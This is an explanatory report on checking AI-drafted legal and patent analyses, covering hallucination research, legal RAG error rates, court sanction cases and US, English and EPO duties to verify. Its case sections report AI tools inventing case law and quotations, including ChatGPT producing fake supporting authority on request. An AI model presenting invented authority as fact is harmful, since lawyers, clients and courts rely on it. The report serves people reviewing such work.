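# Making AI-generated legal and patent analyses reviewable by human professionals

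## What makes an AI-assisted legal or patent analysis reviewable?

An AI-assisted legal or patent analysis applies legal rules to a set of facts and reaches a conclusion, with a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT or Claude) doing some or all of the drafting. Lawyers, patent attorneys, patent examiners and court staff now work from such drafts. A human professional, here called the signatory, still signs, files or relies on the result and answers for every statement in it. An analysis is reviewable if a competent professional can trace each conclusion to stated steps and sources that were actually opened, and can accept or reject it without redoing all the work.

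### The documents and the decisions that follow

*AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) divides a lawyer's work into legal search, building arguments and writing. A research memo gives the rules, the relevant facts and the likely answer to a colleague or client, who then decides whether to sue, settle or drop the matter. A brief uses much the same material to persuade a judge. Contract review identifies risky terms for the people who must sign or renegotiate, and case-file review condenses evidence for a trial team or court staff. Law firms, courts and company legal departments use AI for all of these tasks, according to *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025).

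A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what it protects. For example, a claim might cover a kettle with (a) a heating element, (b) a temperature sensor in the lid and (c) a switch that cuts the power at a temperature the user sets. Each lettered part is a feature, also called a "limitation" or "element" in US practice. Prior art is what was publicly available before the relevant date of the patent application.

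Anticipation means that the invention is not new. Under the US test, set out in the examiners' manual in *2131 Anticipation*, a single piece of prior art must describe every element of the claim, expressly or inherently. An old manual for a kettle with its sensor in the base does not anticipate the claim above, but it may still make the claim obvious. A claim is obvious if a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found the step from the prior art to the invention obvious. To show this, an examiner may combine documents, such as the kettle manual and a leaflet about rice cookers with sensors in their lids. An infringement analysis compares the claim with a product instead of a document. In the simplest case, a rival's kettle infringes if it has all three features.

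From these comparisons come four kinds of opinion.

| Opinion | What it compares | Usual reader | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patentability | Claims of an application with the prior art | Applicant, patent examiner | Whether to file, what to claim, whether to grant |
| Validity | Claims of a granted patent with the prior art | Accused company, licensee, court | Whether to challenge the patent, settle or pay |
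| Infringement | Claims of a granted patent with an existing product | Patent owner, accused company | Whether to sue, license or redesign |
| Freedom to operate | A planned product with other people's patents and pending applications | Product team, management | Whether to launch, redesign, license or stop |

Patentability and validity look alike but have different burdens of proof. An examiner can reject an application on a preponderance of the evidence, while a challenger in a US court needs "clear and convincing" evidence against a granted patent, as the treatise chapter *Chapter §7.01 Statutory Basis* explains. Newcomers also tend to confuse patentability with freedom to operate. The inventor of the lid sensor may get a patent and still be unable to sell the kettle because somebody else holds a patent on the switch. *Freedom to operate*, on the Swiss government's small-business portal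 kmu.admin.ch, warns that even an unintentional infringer may have to withdraw the product or pay damages. No search removes that risk entirely, and *IP and Business*, from the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO, calls an absolute guarantee unattainable.

### How a model writes, and how it errs in good prose

A language model generates text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text lets it assign a probability to each token that might come next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats. This process generates citations the same way it generates the surrounding text, without looking anything up.

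That false statements follow even from flawless training text is the main result of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting an even mix of valid and false statements, and prove that for a model fresh from its first stage of training

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is plausible but false, and err_sort is the share of statements that the same model would sort wrongly. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Models do badly on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If one in five birthdays appears only once in the training text, the analysis predicts errors on at least one in five. The volume and page number of an obscure court decision seem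 to be much the same sort of fact. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a database for documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer using both the question and those documents. If asked for the year of an obscure case, the system can look up the record instead of relying on what the model retained from training. Vendors of legal research tools have marketed this method as a way to eliminate invented citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found false or falsely sourced statements in 17% to 33% of answers.

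Some of the errors came from the search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. A search can also return a document that matches the question's wording but comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or from a line of cases that a higher court has since overruled. Even when the search finds the right document, the model may follow its training instead. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports earlier work in which models judged whether a conclusion followed from a premise based on whether the conclusion was familiar from training, rather than on the premise itself.

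The products that Magesh and colleagues tested have changed since 2024. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives newer figures for eight combinations of search method and model, tested on 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one statement that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The strongest system paired keyword search with GPT-5. On data protection law, only about 1.5% of its statements were faulty, but its answers averaged about 18 statements, so one answer in five contained an error. Half of those answers contained exactly one faulty statement.

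These percentages do not generalize well. On a second set of questions, which a legal expert wrote by hand, the same pairing failed on 34% of civil-code questions, against 8% in the main set. For this pairing, the second set hardly confirms the overall trends, although Das and colleagues take it to do so. The models they tested are also no longer the newest, and current ones may well do better. The type of error seems more likely to persist than the exact rates: a single wrong statement in a long and otherwise sound answer, written as fluently as the rest.

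### Four tests on one paragraph

A reviewer of an AI-assisted legal or patent analysis must be able to check whether each source exists, whether it supports the statement beside it, whether the conclusion follows from the sources, and whether anything important is missing. The paragraph below comes from an invented memo on the law of Arden, a fictional country. It concerns a limitation period, which is the deadline for starting a lawsuit.

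> The client's claim against the surveyor is out of time. A client must sue for negligent advice within three years of suffering loss (Limitation Act, s 14; *Harrow v Pell*, para 31). The surveyor delivered the report on 4 March 2022 (file, doc 7), so the period ended on 4 March 2025. The client sued on 10 June 2025 (file, doc 22).

A reviewer can check whether a cited source exists by looking it up. If Arden's courts never decided *Harrow v Pell*, the reference is a fabricated citation. The reviewer also has to check the pincite, the exact page or paragraph cited, because a real source may lack the cited passage. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research once attributed a statement about deadlines to a paragraph of Rule 4007 of the US bankruptcy rules. The rule is real, but Magesh and colleagues found no such paragraph. A fabricated citation does not prove the legal point wrong, and in the memo, section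 14 alone might be enough to support it.

Suppose that *Harrow v Pell* is real, but paragraph 31 only records what one side's barrister argued. The memo then has an unsupported citation, meaning that the source is real but doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Researchers also call such a citation "misgrounded". In one of the tests by Magesh and colleagues, a tool answered a question about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004 by citing a real case about deadlines in the tax court. They point out that if a cited source only had to exist, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would count as free of hallucinations. A reviewer has to open the source and read it to check whether it supports the claim.

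A memo's conclusion can be wrong even if its sources are real and reported accurately. Under the rule, the three years run from the loss, but the memo counts them from delivery of the report and gives no date of loss. Suppose the file shows that the client bought the building on 20 June 2022, in reliance on the report, and first suffered loss that day. The period then ran until 20 June 2025, and the client sued ten days before it ended. A reviewer can see this mistake because the memo sets out the rule, the date and the calculation separately. If it had contained only the sentence "the claim is out of time under section 14", the reviewer could not have seen the mistake from the text alone.

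Finally, suppose that section 21 of the Act pauses the limitation period while the parties negotiate under a written standstill agreement, and that document 15 in the file is such an agreement, in force from February to June 2025. The client then sued in time, even counting from the memo's starting date. No citation in the paragraph leads to section 21 or document 15, so a reviewer who opens every cited source and checks every step will miss them. Finding an omission takes a fresh search or knowledge of the field, and there is no clear point at which to stop searching. A draft can at least state where its author or system looked.

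Published error rates are a poor measure of omissions. Magesh and colleagues coded an answer as correct if its contents were right, even if it did not fully address the question, and Das and colleagues counted faulty statements, which do not include omissions. A tool could score well on both measures and still leave out section 21. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats model error as inherent and tries to show the human checker both omissions and unsupported statements in summaries of sworn testimony.

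The same tests apply to patents. For anticipation, the reviewer asks whether the earlier document exists and is early enough, whether its passages disclose the features, whether it covers the whole claim by itself, and whether the analyst skipped a feature. The step from sources to conclusion can be subtle. A training example in the US patent office's *vILT Combined 102 and 103 Workshop DEC2018* (2018) concerns a claim that requires enough of the drug indomethacin to inhibit prostaglandin synthesis. One document, Martinez, discloses every feature, but the examiner needs a second, Henley, to show that the dose in Martinez has that effect. Martinez still anticipates the claim, because Henley adds no feature and only proves what was inherent in Martinez. Unless the analysis explained why it cited Henley, a reviewer who only counted documents would reject a sound argument.

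### The argument on the page and the computation behind it

Someone who asks why a memo treats a claim as out of time may want the justification, meaning the rule, the facts and the steps between them, or may want to know how the model's computation produced those words. These questions need different evidence. Magesh and colleagues called it an open problem to explain why a model errs on one question and not another, but they found the errors and proposed likely causes by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved.

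Professional reviewers need the justification for a conclusion, meaning the law and facts that support it, rather than a record of how the model computed it. Whether a client can still sue, for example, depends on the Limitation Act, the case law and the dates in the file. A complete record of the computation would not show that Arden's parliament amended section 14 last year. A poor computation also does not invalidate a good argument. If a model guesses a citation and the decision is real, on point and still good law, the citation is good. Some models print an account of their reasoning before the answer. Whether that account matches the computation is a separate research question. A reviewer can use the account as a list of claims to check, but it does not show that any of them is true.

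Patent examiners are already expected to give reasons that others can review. Wiki Law School's *MPEP 2100* reproduces six steps for US examiners, the last of which is to "clearly communicate findings, conclusions and their bases". An applicant can respond to those bases without a record of the examiner's thinking.

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) argues that systems built to predict tokens obscure the reasoning behind their output, and that their fluency invites over-reliance, where a reviewer accepts a wrong answer to a question they would have judged correctly on their own. Together, the paper argues, these problems weaken the explanations that European law promises. The objection is strongest where a court uses such a system to help decide a person's case. It applies more narrowly to a memo. If the model produced its answer first and the supporting reasons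 afterwards, the reasons may all favor that answer, even if each is real and accurate. Checking the citations will not expose this, so the reviewer also has to look for authorities on the other side.

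## What happens when the output is not checked?

In 2023 lawyers suing the airline Avianca in a New York federal court filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data, the court found that two of the lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and then making misleading statements to the court. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts it as the second American case of its kind. Although the case made the front page of the *New York Times*, there were 1,238 more by 27 July 2026.

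### What the count includes

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the database behind that number. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material an AI system made up. It also includes a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The database had 1,522 entries at the end of May 2026 and 2,184 when Vaquill checked it again in October, including 1,492 from the United States. A June breakdown in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gives 173 for Canada, 74 for Australia and 59 for Britain. The database is crowd-sourced, so the differences between countries partly reflect who submits cases.

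Self-represented people account for 885 of the US entries in October and lawyers for 587. Langham's July figures also list judges and expert witnesses separately.

| US entries | Self-represented | Lawyers | Judges | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 308 | 208 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 405 | 256 | 4 | 2 |

Seven months of 2026 thus produced more US entries than all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and the third quarter of 2026. Decisions can take a while to reach a list like this one, which would make the latest counts too low, so it seems too early to conclude that cases are declining. In Canada, a separate tracker, Courtready, had 104 decisions for 2025 and 146 for January to late September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée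 par l'IA* (2026).

A case can appear in Charlotin's database even if the court punished no one. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median amount was $3,000 across the 158 entries with a meaningful dollar figure, and these amounts may include the other side's legal fees.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind 114 of the US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Solo practices and firms of at most 25 lawyers made up 90% of them. She describes the typical case as a small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. But she notes that small practices dominate the American profession, so the 90% doesn't establish that their lawyers are more careless. Her sample also includes two firms with over 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan. The tool is named in only 34 cases. ChatGPT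 appears in 18, AI tools from Westlaw in six and from LexisNexis in three, so paying for a specialist product did not remove the need to check.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports on a LawDistrict review of 3,609 errors in US cases. About 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real decisions and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misdescriptions is probably higher, because someone has to read the decision to find one, while anyone can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist.

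Charlotin points out that there are more fake citations than his database lists. It includes an error only if someone noticed it and a court then wrote about it. A false citation that the judge and both parties overlook is therefore missing, as is an error in an unfiled memo that a lawyer uses, unchecked, to talk a client out of a good claim. If the other side spots a mistake and the parties settle, the court may never mention it. The database also can't supply an error rate, because no one knows how many AI-assisted filings were fine.

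### Four failed checks

Lexos Media IP owns patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website, and it sued the retailer Overstock for infringing three of them. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert because he had used only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". It argued that Lexos could not prove infringement without him. Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with over thirty years in practice, drafted the response and twice asked ChatGPT for case law. The second time, he told it to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas describes eleven defects in the brief Seth filed.

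Only one of the eleven items cites a case that does not exist. The docket number given for that case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, belongs to a Social Security appeal over which the judge reading the brief had presided. Most of the other items attribute invented quotations or an invented holding to a real decision. For example, Lexos quoted *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* as holding that a court should not exclude expert testimony simply because the expert applied a wrong claim construction (the meaning given to a term in the patent). The quotation is invented, and in the real decision the appeal court approved the exclusion of expert evidence that rested on a wrong construction. Seth had asked ChatGPT for authority that supported his side, and ChatGPT supplied it. Someone who checked only that each case existed would have caught *Hockett* and the wrong reference for one other case, but missed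 nearly all the other errors.

Seth told the court that about 95% of the brief was his own work. The judge was unimpressed because ChatGPT had supplied every authority specific to the disputed point. Reviewers can't gauge the risk well from the share of text that AI wrote if AI also supplied the legal authorities.

Five lawyers signed the filings, and Seth had not told the other four that he had used ChatGPT. The out-of-state team had to file through a local lawyer, David Cooper, who received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full but checked no citations because none looked odd to him. He had caught an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, but fabricated citations are usually complete. Michael Doell, an associate, added exhibit numbers and suggested corrections to typos, and nobody expected him to question the senior lawyer's legal analysis. Christopher Joe, the lead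 attorney, and his colleague Kenneth Kula never opened either document. Their firm banned the use of AI, and they seem to have thought that the ban made checking unnecessary.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found all five in breach of Rule 11, under which a signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law. It imposed no further sanctions on Doell. It fined Seth $5,000, revoked his permission to appear there and ordered him to report himself to the disciplinary authorities that license him. The judge also refused to let Lexos substitute better authorities and allowed only a version with the bad material cut out, which kept three case citations, all on general points. Overstock's lawyers had found the errors, but the judge learned of them only months later, when taking up the motions.

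In the Illinois case, the partner who researched parts of a motion and the partner who signed it each relied on colleagues to make sure the law was right. The Chicago Housing Authority had lost a $24 million verdict over lead paint, and its law firm, Goldberg Segalla, filed a motion attacking the result. Danielle Malaty, a partner, researched parts of the motion with ChatGPT and did not check the citations, knowing that other partners would review her work. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) recounts that Larry Mason, who led the case and signed the motion, gave the draft "a final look-through" for typos and for the facts of the trial. He did not expect to check over 58 cases himself, and for the law he relied on a partner who co-led the firm's appellate group.

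One of the authorities in the motion, *Mack v. Anderson*, did not exist. The motion cited it on the main dispute about evidence at the trial. Mason knew of no discussion of the case inside the firm before the plaintiffs reported that they couldn't find it. A careful reader might have become suspicious without searching a database, because the motion attributed the decision to the Supreme Court but cited the reports of the state's intermediate appellate court.

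Mason repeatedly told the judge that the problem was limited to one case. The plaintiffs then listed fourteen places where the motion cited decisions for points they do not support. For example, the motion cited *Barry v. Owens-Corning* as approving a cut to an excessive award, but the court had refused to cut an award of $12 million. Goldberg Segalla blamed AI for two invented cases in its filings but did not do so for the other errors, so some of the misdescriptions may be human error, which would have needed the same check. Mason had to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. Malaty, whom the firm had fired, was not sanctioned in this case. She had earlier published on the use of AI in legal work and was among the firm's lawyers who had cautioned against accepting AI output without checking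 it.

The Straits Times reports that in a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026, he granted part of the motion but fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

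The clerk's discovery was evidence that the whole draft was unreliable, but the lawyer treated it as a list of errors to fix. Unless a model has the text of the decision, asking it to fix a false quotation amounts to asking for another plausible one. Deleting the citation may not be enough either. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the lawyers removed fake decisions but left in the statements of law those decisions had been cited to support. According to Vaquill, the court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a coverup. Vaquill puts the eventual bill at about $110,000.

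The fourth case ended worst for the client. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, a company that two toy businesses had sued over trademarks. His brief of June 2025 cited at least thirteen nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. A co-defendant's lawyer, Joel MacMull, sent him a list. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive research subscription and could not verify some of the citations. He had also cross-checked with other tools, one of which had AI functions, but they had flagged nothing. He asked MacMull three times to check the corrected draft.

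Feldman's attempts to explain himself made matters worse. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes a response in which he contrasted his own conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. He attributed a quotation to the *Mata* decision that actually came from an article on a law firm's website about an analysis of the case. A later brief cited a non-existent *Himmelstein* decision in place of a real one that Feldman had cited correctly months earlier. He defended the citation with a screenshot of search results that included a case with a similar name. Reading that case would have shown him that it concerned a different statute.

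In February 2026 Failla struck Affable's filings and entered default judgment, so the company lost without a ruling on its defense. This was an extreme response to a lawyer, Feldman, who kept filing AI hallucinations after warnings, and few clients are likely to suffer the same. Affable can perhaps recover something by suing Feldman for malpractice, the remedy suggested in *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors.

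### On appeal, and in judges' own decisions

Several US appeals courts dealt with invented legal authorities in 2026, and their responses varied in severity. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. Charlotin records that in *United States v. Farris*, where counsel had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer from the case without pay. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that a Seventh Circuit majority only told a lawyer to take more care, despite what a dissenting judge called an astonishing number of erroneous citations.

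State supreme courts have also handled such cases. In February, Nebraska lawyer Greg Lake told the justices that he had uploaded a working draft by mistake and denied having used AI, but they still referred him for discipline, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A sanction can also count against a lawyer in other courts. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* describes a judge who was troubled by Michael Morgan's request to appear in his court because of Morgan's part in an earlier Wyoming case. In that case, the in-house AI platform at Morgan's firm had invented eight decisions.

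False authority in a judge's decision is potentially more serious, because the decision binds the parties unless somebody gets it overturned. Langham's figures include eight US entries for judges in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. One from May is *H. C. v. Contreras*, in which a California appeal court reversed the judgment below and sent the case back. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as the party using AI, and records one fabricated decision and one misrepresented legal rule, but he marks the AI use as "implied". The entry is good evidence that false authority reached a court's decision, but weak evidence that the judge used a model, because a judge who trusts a lawyer's brief can make the same mistake without AI.

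When a court exposes an invented case, it can also help to spread the case's name. To explain the problem in *Lexos*, the judge printed the full reference for *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, so anyone who searches a legal database for that name may now find a genuine federal opinion. Reading the opinion will show that the case does not exist, but a person or citation-checking program that only checks whether the search returned something might conclude that it does. This risk is inferred from how searching works, and it did not decide any of these cases. The presence of invented authorities in real databases is documented, though, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how research databases have chosen to represent them. Feldman's quotation from *Mata* is a documented example of a similar problem. A brief presented a commentator's sentence about that decision, which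 concerned fake citations, as the court's own words.

Such filings also harm the judges whose names appear on decisions they never wrote. The Straits Times notes that Judge Linda Kevins of New York raised this in a January ruling, along with the time and money that the other party and the court waste on these filings.

### Patent work that no court sees

In all four cases, someone outside the drafter's team found errors that the team had let through. Overstock's lawyers had good reason to read Lexos's citations closely, but much patent work has no such reader. A company that commissions an opinion on whether it can launch a product wants to rely on that opinion, and its competitors never see it. The harm documented in *Lexos* is also a litigation harm, even though the case concerned a patent. The three harms below are inferences from how patents work, and none of the four cases is an example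 of them.

Suppose an AI-drafted patentability opinion on the kettle with a temperature sensor in its lid misses a reference, an old leaflet showing a kettle with every feature of the claim. The inventor applies, the examiner also misses the leaflet, and the patent office grants the patent. Years later, the inventor sues a rival, who has a strong motive to search harder and finds the leaflet. The inventor may lose the patent after paying for the application, the renewal fees and much of a lawsuit. Checking the citations in the original opinion would not have turned up the leaflet.

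A wrong clearance opinion can cause harm sooner. If it is based on a misreading of a patent on the kettle's switch and wrongly clears the product, the manufacturer builds and ships the kettle. It may then have to withdraw the product or pay damages, as the Swiss government's portal warns. This risk is documented, but the claim that an unchecked AI analysis has exposed a company to it is an inference. An opinion can also report a risk that doesn't exist. The manufacturer then redesigns the switch or drops the product, and will probably never find out that it didn't need to.

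The narrow claim is the hardest of the three to notice. Suppose the inventor wrote in the notes that the sensor works equally well in the lid or the handle, but the only drawing has it in the lid. A model drafting from these papers writes "a temperature sensor in the lid", and the attorney approves the claim after confirming that every word matches the drawing. A rival's kettle with the sensor in the handle lacks that feature of the claim, so on the simplest test it does not infringe. The draft contains no false statement and cites no source that a reviewer could check. The examiner has no reason to object, since a narrower claim is easier to distinguish from the prior art, and the inventor will see the quick grant as good work.

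## Who is responsible for checking, and what must they check?

In the US federal courts, whoever presents a document to the judge is responsible for it, no matter who or what wrote it. That duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which judges were enforcing decades before language models existed. The US patent office has a very similar rule. Neither rule covers an opinion that only the client reads, so the duty to check that work comes from the rules of the profession.

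### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11(b), a lawyer or self-represented party who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as delay, and that its legal arguments have support in existing law or a serious case for changing the law. That person also certifies that the paper's factual claims have evidence behind them or, if the paper flags them, probably will after further investigation, and that its denials of fact are warranted on the evidence or reasonably reflect a lack of information.

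The signer certifies all this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which is less than a guarantee. A lawyer who reads the cases but misjudges a difficult point has probably complied, while one who never opened them cannot show that they made any inquiry.

The patent office's equivalent of Rule 11(b) is section 11.18 of title 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations (37 CFR 11.18), which has the same substantive requirements according to the office's guidance on AI tools (USPTO, 2024). Signers also certify that statements of their own knowledge are true and that they believe their other statements to be true. A knowingly false statement can be a crime. Signers must enter their signatures themselves and may not have a secretary or an AI tool do it for them.

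The USPTO can strike a defective paper, refer the signer for discipline or end the proceedings. The client may also be penalized for its representative's misconduct. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Company sanctioned for its agent's misconduct before USPTO* (2026) reports a ruling that left a company sanctioned because its representatives had submitted false signatures.

### Why trusting the tool is not an inquiry

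Two months before the guidance, the office's director told its tribunals that assuming an AI tool is accurate is not a reasonable inquiry. Vidal (2024) writes in *The Applicability of Existing Regulations as to Party and Practitioner Misconduct* that an inquiry can include finding out how a paper was prepared, checking whether that method introduced errors or omissions, and verifying every factual and legal statement.

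The April guidance repeats the point and explains that signers certify what they know and believe, and can only gain that knowledge by reviewing the paper. They cannot rely on an AI tool for that knowledge, because the tool can omit, misstate or invent material. If AI drafts part of a reply to an examiner, for example, the signer has to check the citations and make sure the law supports the arguments.

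Having a second AI tool review the first one's work does not ensure that the citations are correct. Brian Mitchell, a registered patent attorney, used AI to prepare a chart of proposed claim meanings for a Pennsylvania court and, according to *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026), had another AI tool review it. False citations to the patent's intrinsic record, meaning the patent itself and the file of its examination, still reached the court. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) points out that AI had invented citations to this record, not to case law. A reviewer of such a chart therefore has to look up each cited passage in the patent or its file, even when the patent is known to exist.

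Mitchell corrected the chart within a day, and the court imposed no sanction. National Law Review's *Hallucinated Help* reports that he still accepted a public reprimand from the patent office in July 2026, although he had never appeared before it. He was reprimanded for breaching duties that included competence and diligence.

The duty also applies when no AI is used. In March 2025 the office reprimanded Anthony Matos for citing cases he had found through blog posts and articles but had not read. According to *The Citation Snafu*, he told the office's trademark tribunal that his practice had no access to the reports, but the tribunal did not accept that as an excuse.

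### Lists of prior art that a tool compiled

A US patent applicant lists known prior art for the examiner on a form called an information disclosure statement. AI can collect the documents and fill in the form, but the USPTO treats the signature as certifying that the signer reviewed the form and every document on it. The signer should then remove anything clearly irrelevant, and anything marginally relevant that only repeats what other documents show. A bloated list could count as a paper filed for an improper purpose, because it wastes the examiner's time.

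Suppose a tool finds 200 leaflets that might be relevant to the kettle with a sensor in its lid. The search may take minutes, but the attorney can't sign a list of all 200 without reviewing each one.

The attorney also can't safely file only the ten documents that the tool ranks highest. Inventors, their attorneys and others substantively involved in an application must disclose everything they know to be material to patentability, and they can't transfer that duty to another person or to software. If the attorney knows that leaflet 140 shows the whole kettle, its low rank doesn't excuse leaving it out. The attorney can reasonably use the ranking to decide what to read first, but not to decide what to disclose to the examiner.

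The guidance also calls for extra care with AI-drafted descriptions and drawings. An applicant can't add new matter after filing, so an error that a reviewer finds later may be impossible to fix.

The April 2024 guidance appears to remain in effect. In April 2026, the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page listed it as current and the February 2024 guidance on inventorship as archived. The office had rescinded the inventorship guidance in November 2025, which undercuts some passages of the April 2024 guidance. Those passages tell applicants to disclose claims to which no human made a "significant contribution", under a test designed for joint inventors. National Law Review's *Preexamination III* explains that the office now applies that test only to joint inventorship among humans and otherwise asks whether a person conceived the invention. The passages on reviewing papers rest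 on 11.18, which the rescission did not affect. They would lose little even if the office withdrew the guidance, since it never had the force of law.

### Professional duties and a colleague's check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, applies the association's model conduct rules to generative AI. It is advisory, because each state adopts and enforces its own rules. Under the opinion, a competent lawyer must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and can't do, and the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool by comparing its summaries of a sample of contracts with the contracts themselves may not have to reread the whole set.

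That is more permissive than the patent office's position on prior art lists, and its reliability depends on how well the sample represents the work. The best system that Das and colleagues tested did much worse on one set of civil-code questions than on another. Similarly, good results on a firm's standard leases would be weak evidence of how a system handles its shipping contracts.

For court filings, the opinion expects lawyers to check the analysis as well as the citations, and to correct errors that include a failure to mention controlling authority. This goes further than Rule 11, because the model rules separately require a lawyer to tell the court about controlling authority directly against the client's position if the other side hasn't. The defendant's lawyer would have to disclose a provision like Section 21 in the Arden memo, which could pause the deadline.

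To protect confidentiality, the ABA wants lawyers to get the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. For patent work, the USPTO also warns that an AI system may store data abroad. Sending technical details there can breach export rules, and a foreign filing license does not permit an applicant to export them to prepare a US application.

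Under the opinion, supervision means that a firm's managers set clear policies on AI and that supervising lawyers make reasonable efforts to see that staff and outside contractors follow them. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), the US Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility under Rule 11 as personal and nondelegable. A later amendment made firms jointly responsible in most cases, but did not release the signer.

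But the committee that drafted the 1983 version of the rule listed reliance on another lawyer among the factors in whether an inquiry was reasonable, so some reliance must be acceptable.

Recent decisions mostly show what does not count as a reasonable inquiry. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that the judge in *Lexos* thought associate Michael Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position", but held that a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the errors. The Oregon Court of Appeals took the same view of a lawyer who had delegated research to staff. Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI* quotes its ruling that the signer certifies the citations whether a partner, an associate or a computer produced the draft. *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026)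 reports that the lawyers the Ninth Circuit suspended in June 2026 had not vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers.

None of these signatories could name a colleague who had opened every source. A lawyer would have a much better argument if they had assigned that job to a competent person, received a record of what that person compared, and followed up on anything odd. The lawyer would still answer for any mistake, and it is uncertain how a court would treat the argument.

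Opposing counsel may also have some responsibility. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit was troubled, "albeit to a lesser degree", that the other side had not noticed that two cited cases did not exist. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) notes that the court stopped short of imposing a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief.

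### England, the European Patent Office and New South Wales

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the Divisional Court in London held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. Its examples were the official databases of legislation and judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. In the case heard alongside *Ayinde*, the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The judges also expect heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and said that the court was likely to ask at future hearings whether they had.

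The Guidelines for Examination of the European Patent Office (EPO) make parties and their representatives responsible for what they file, whether or not AI helped to prepare it. The EPO has less to enforce than the US office because European applicants have no general duty to disclose all the material prior art they know of. The American problem of AI-compiled prior art lists therefore hardly arises.

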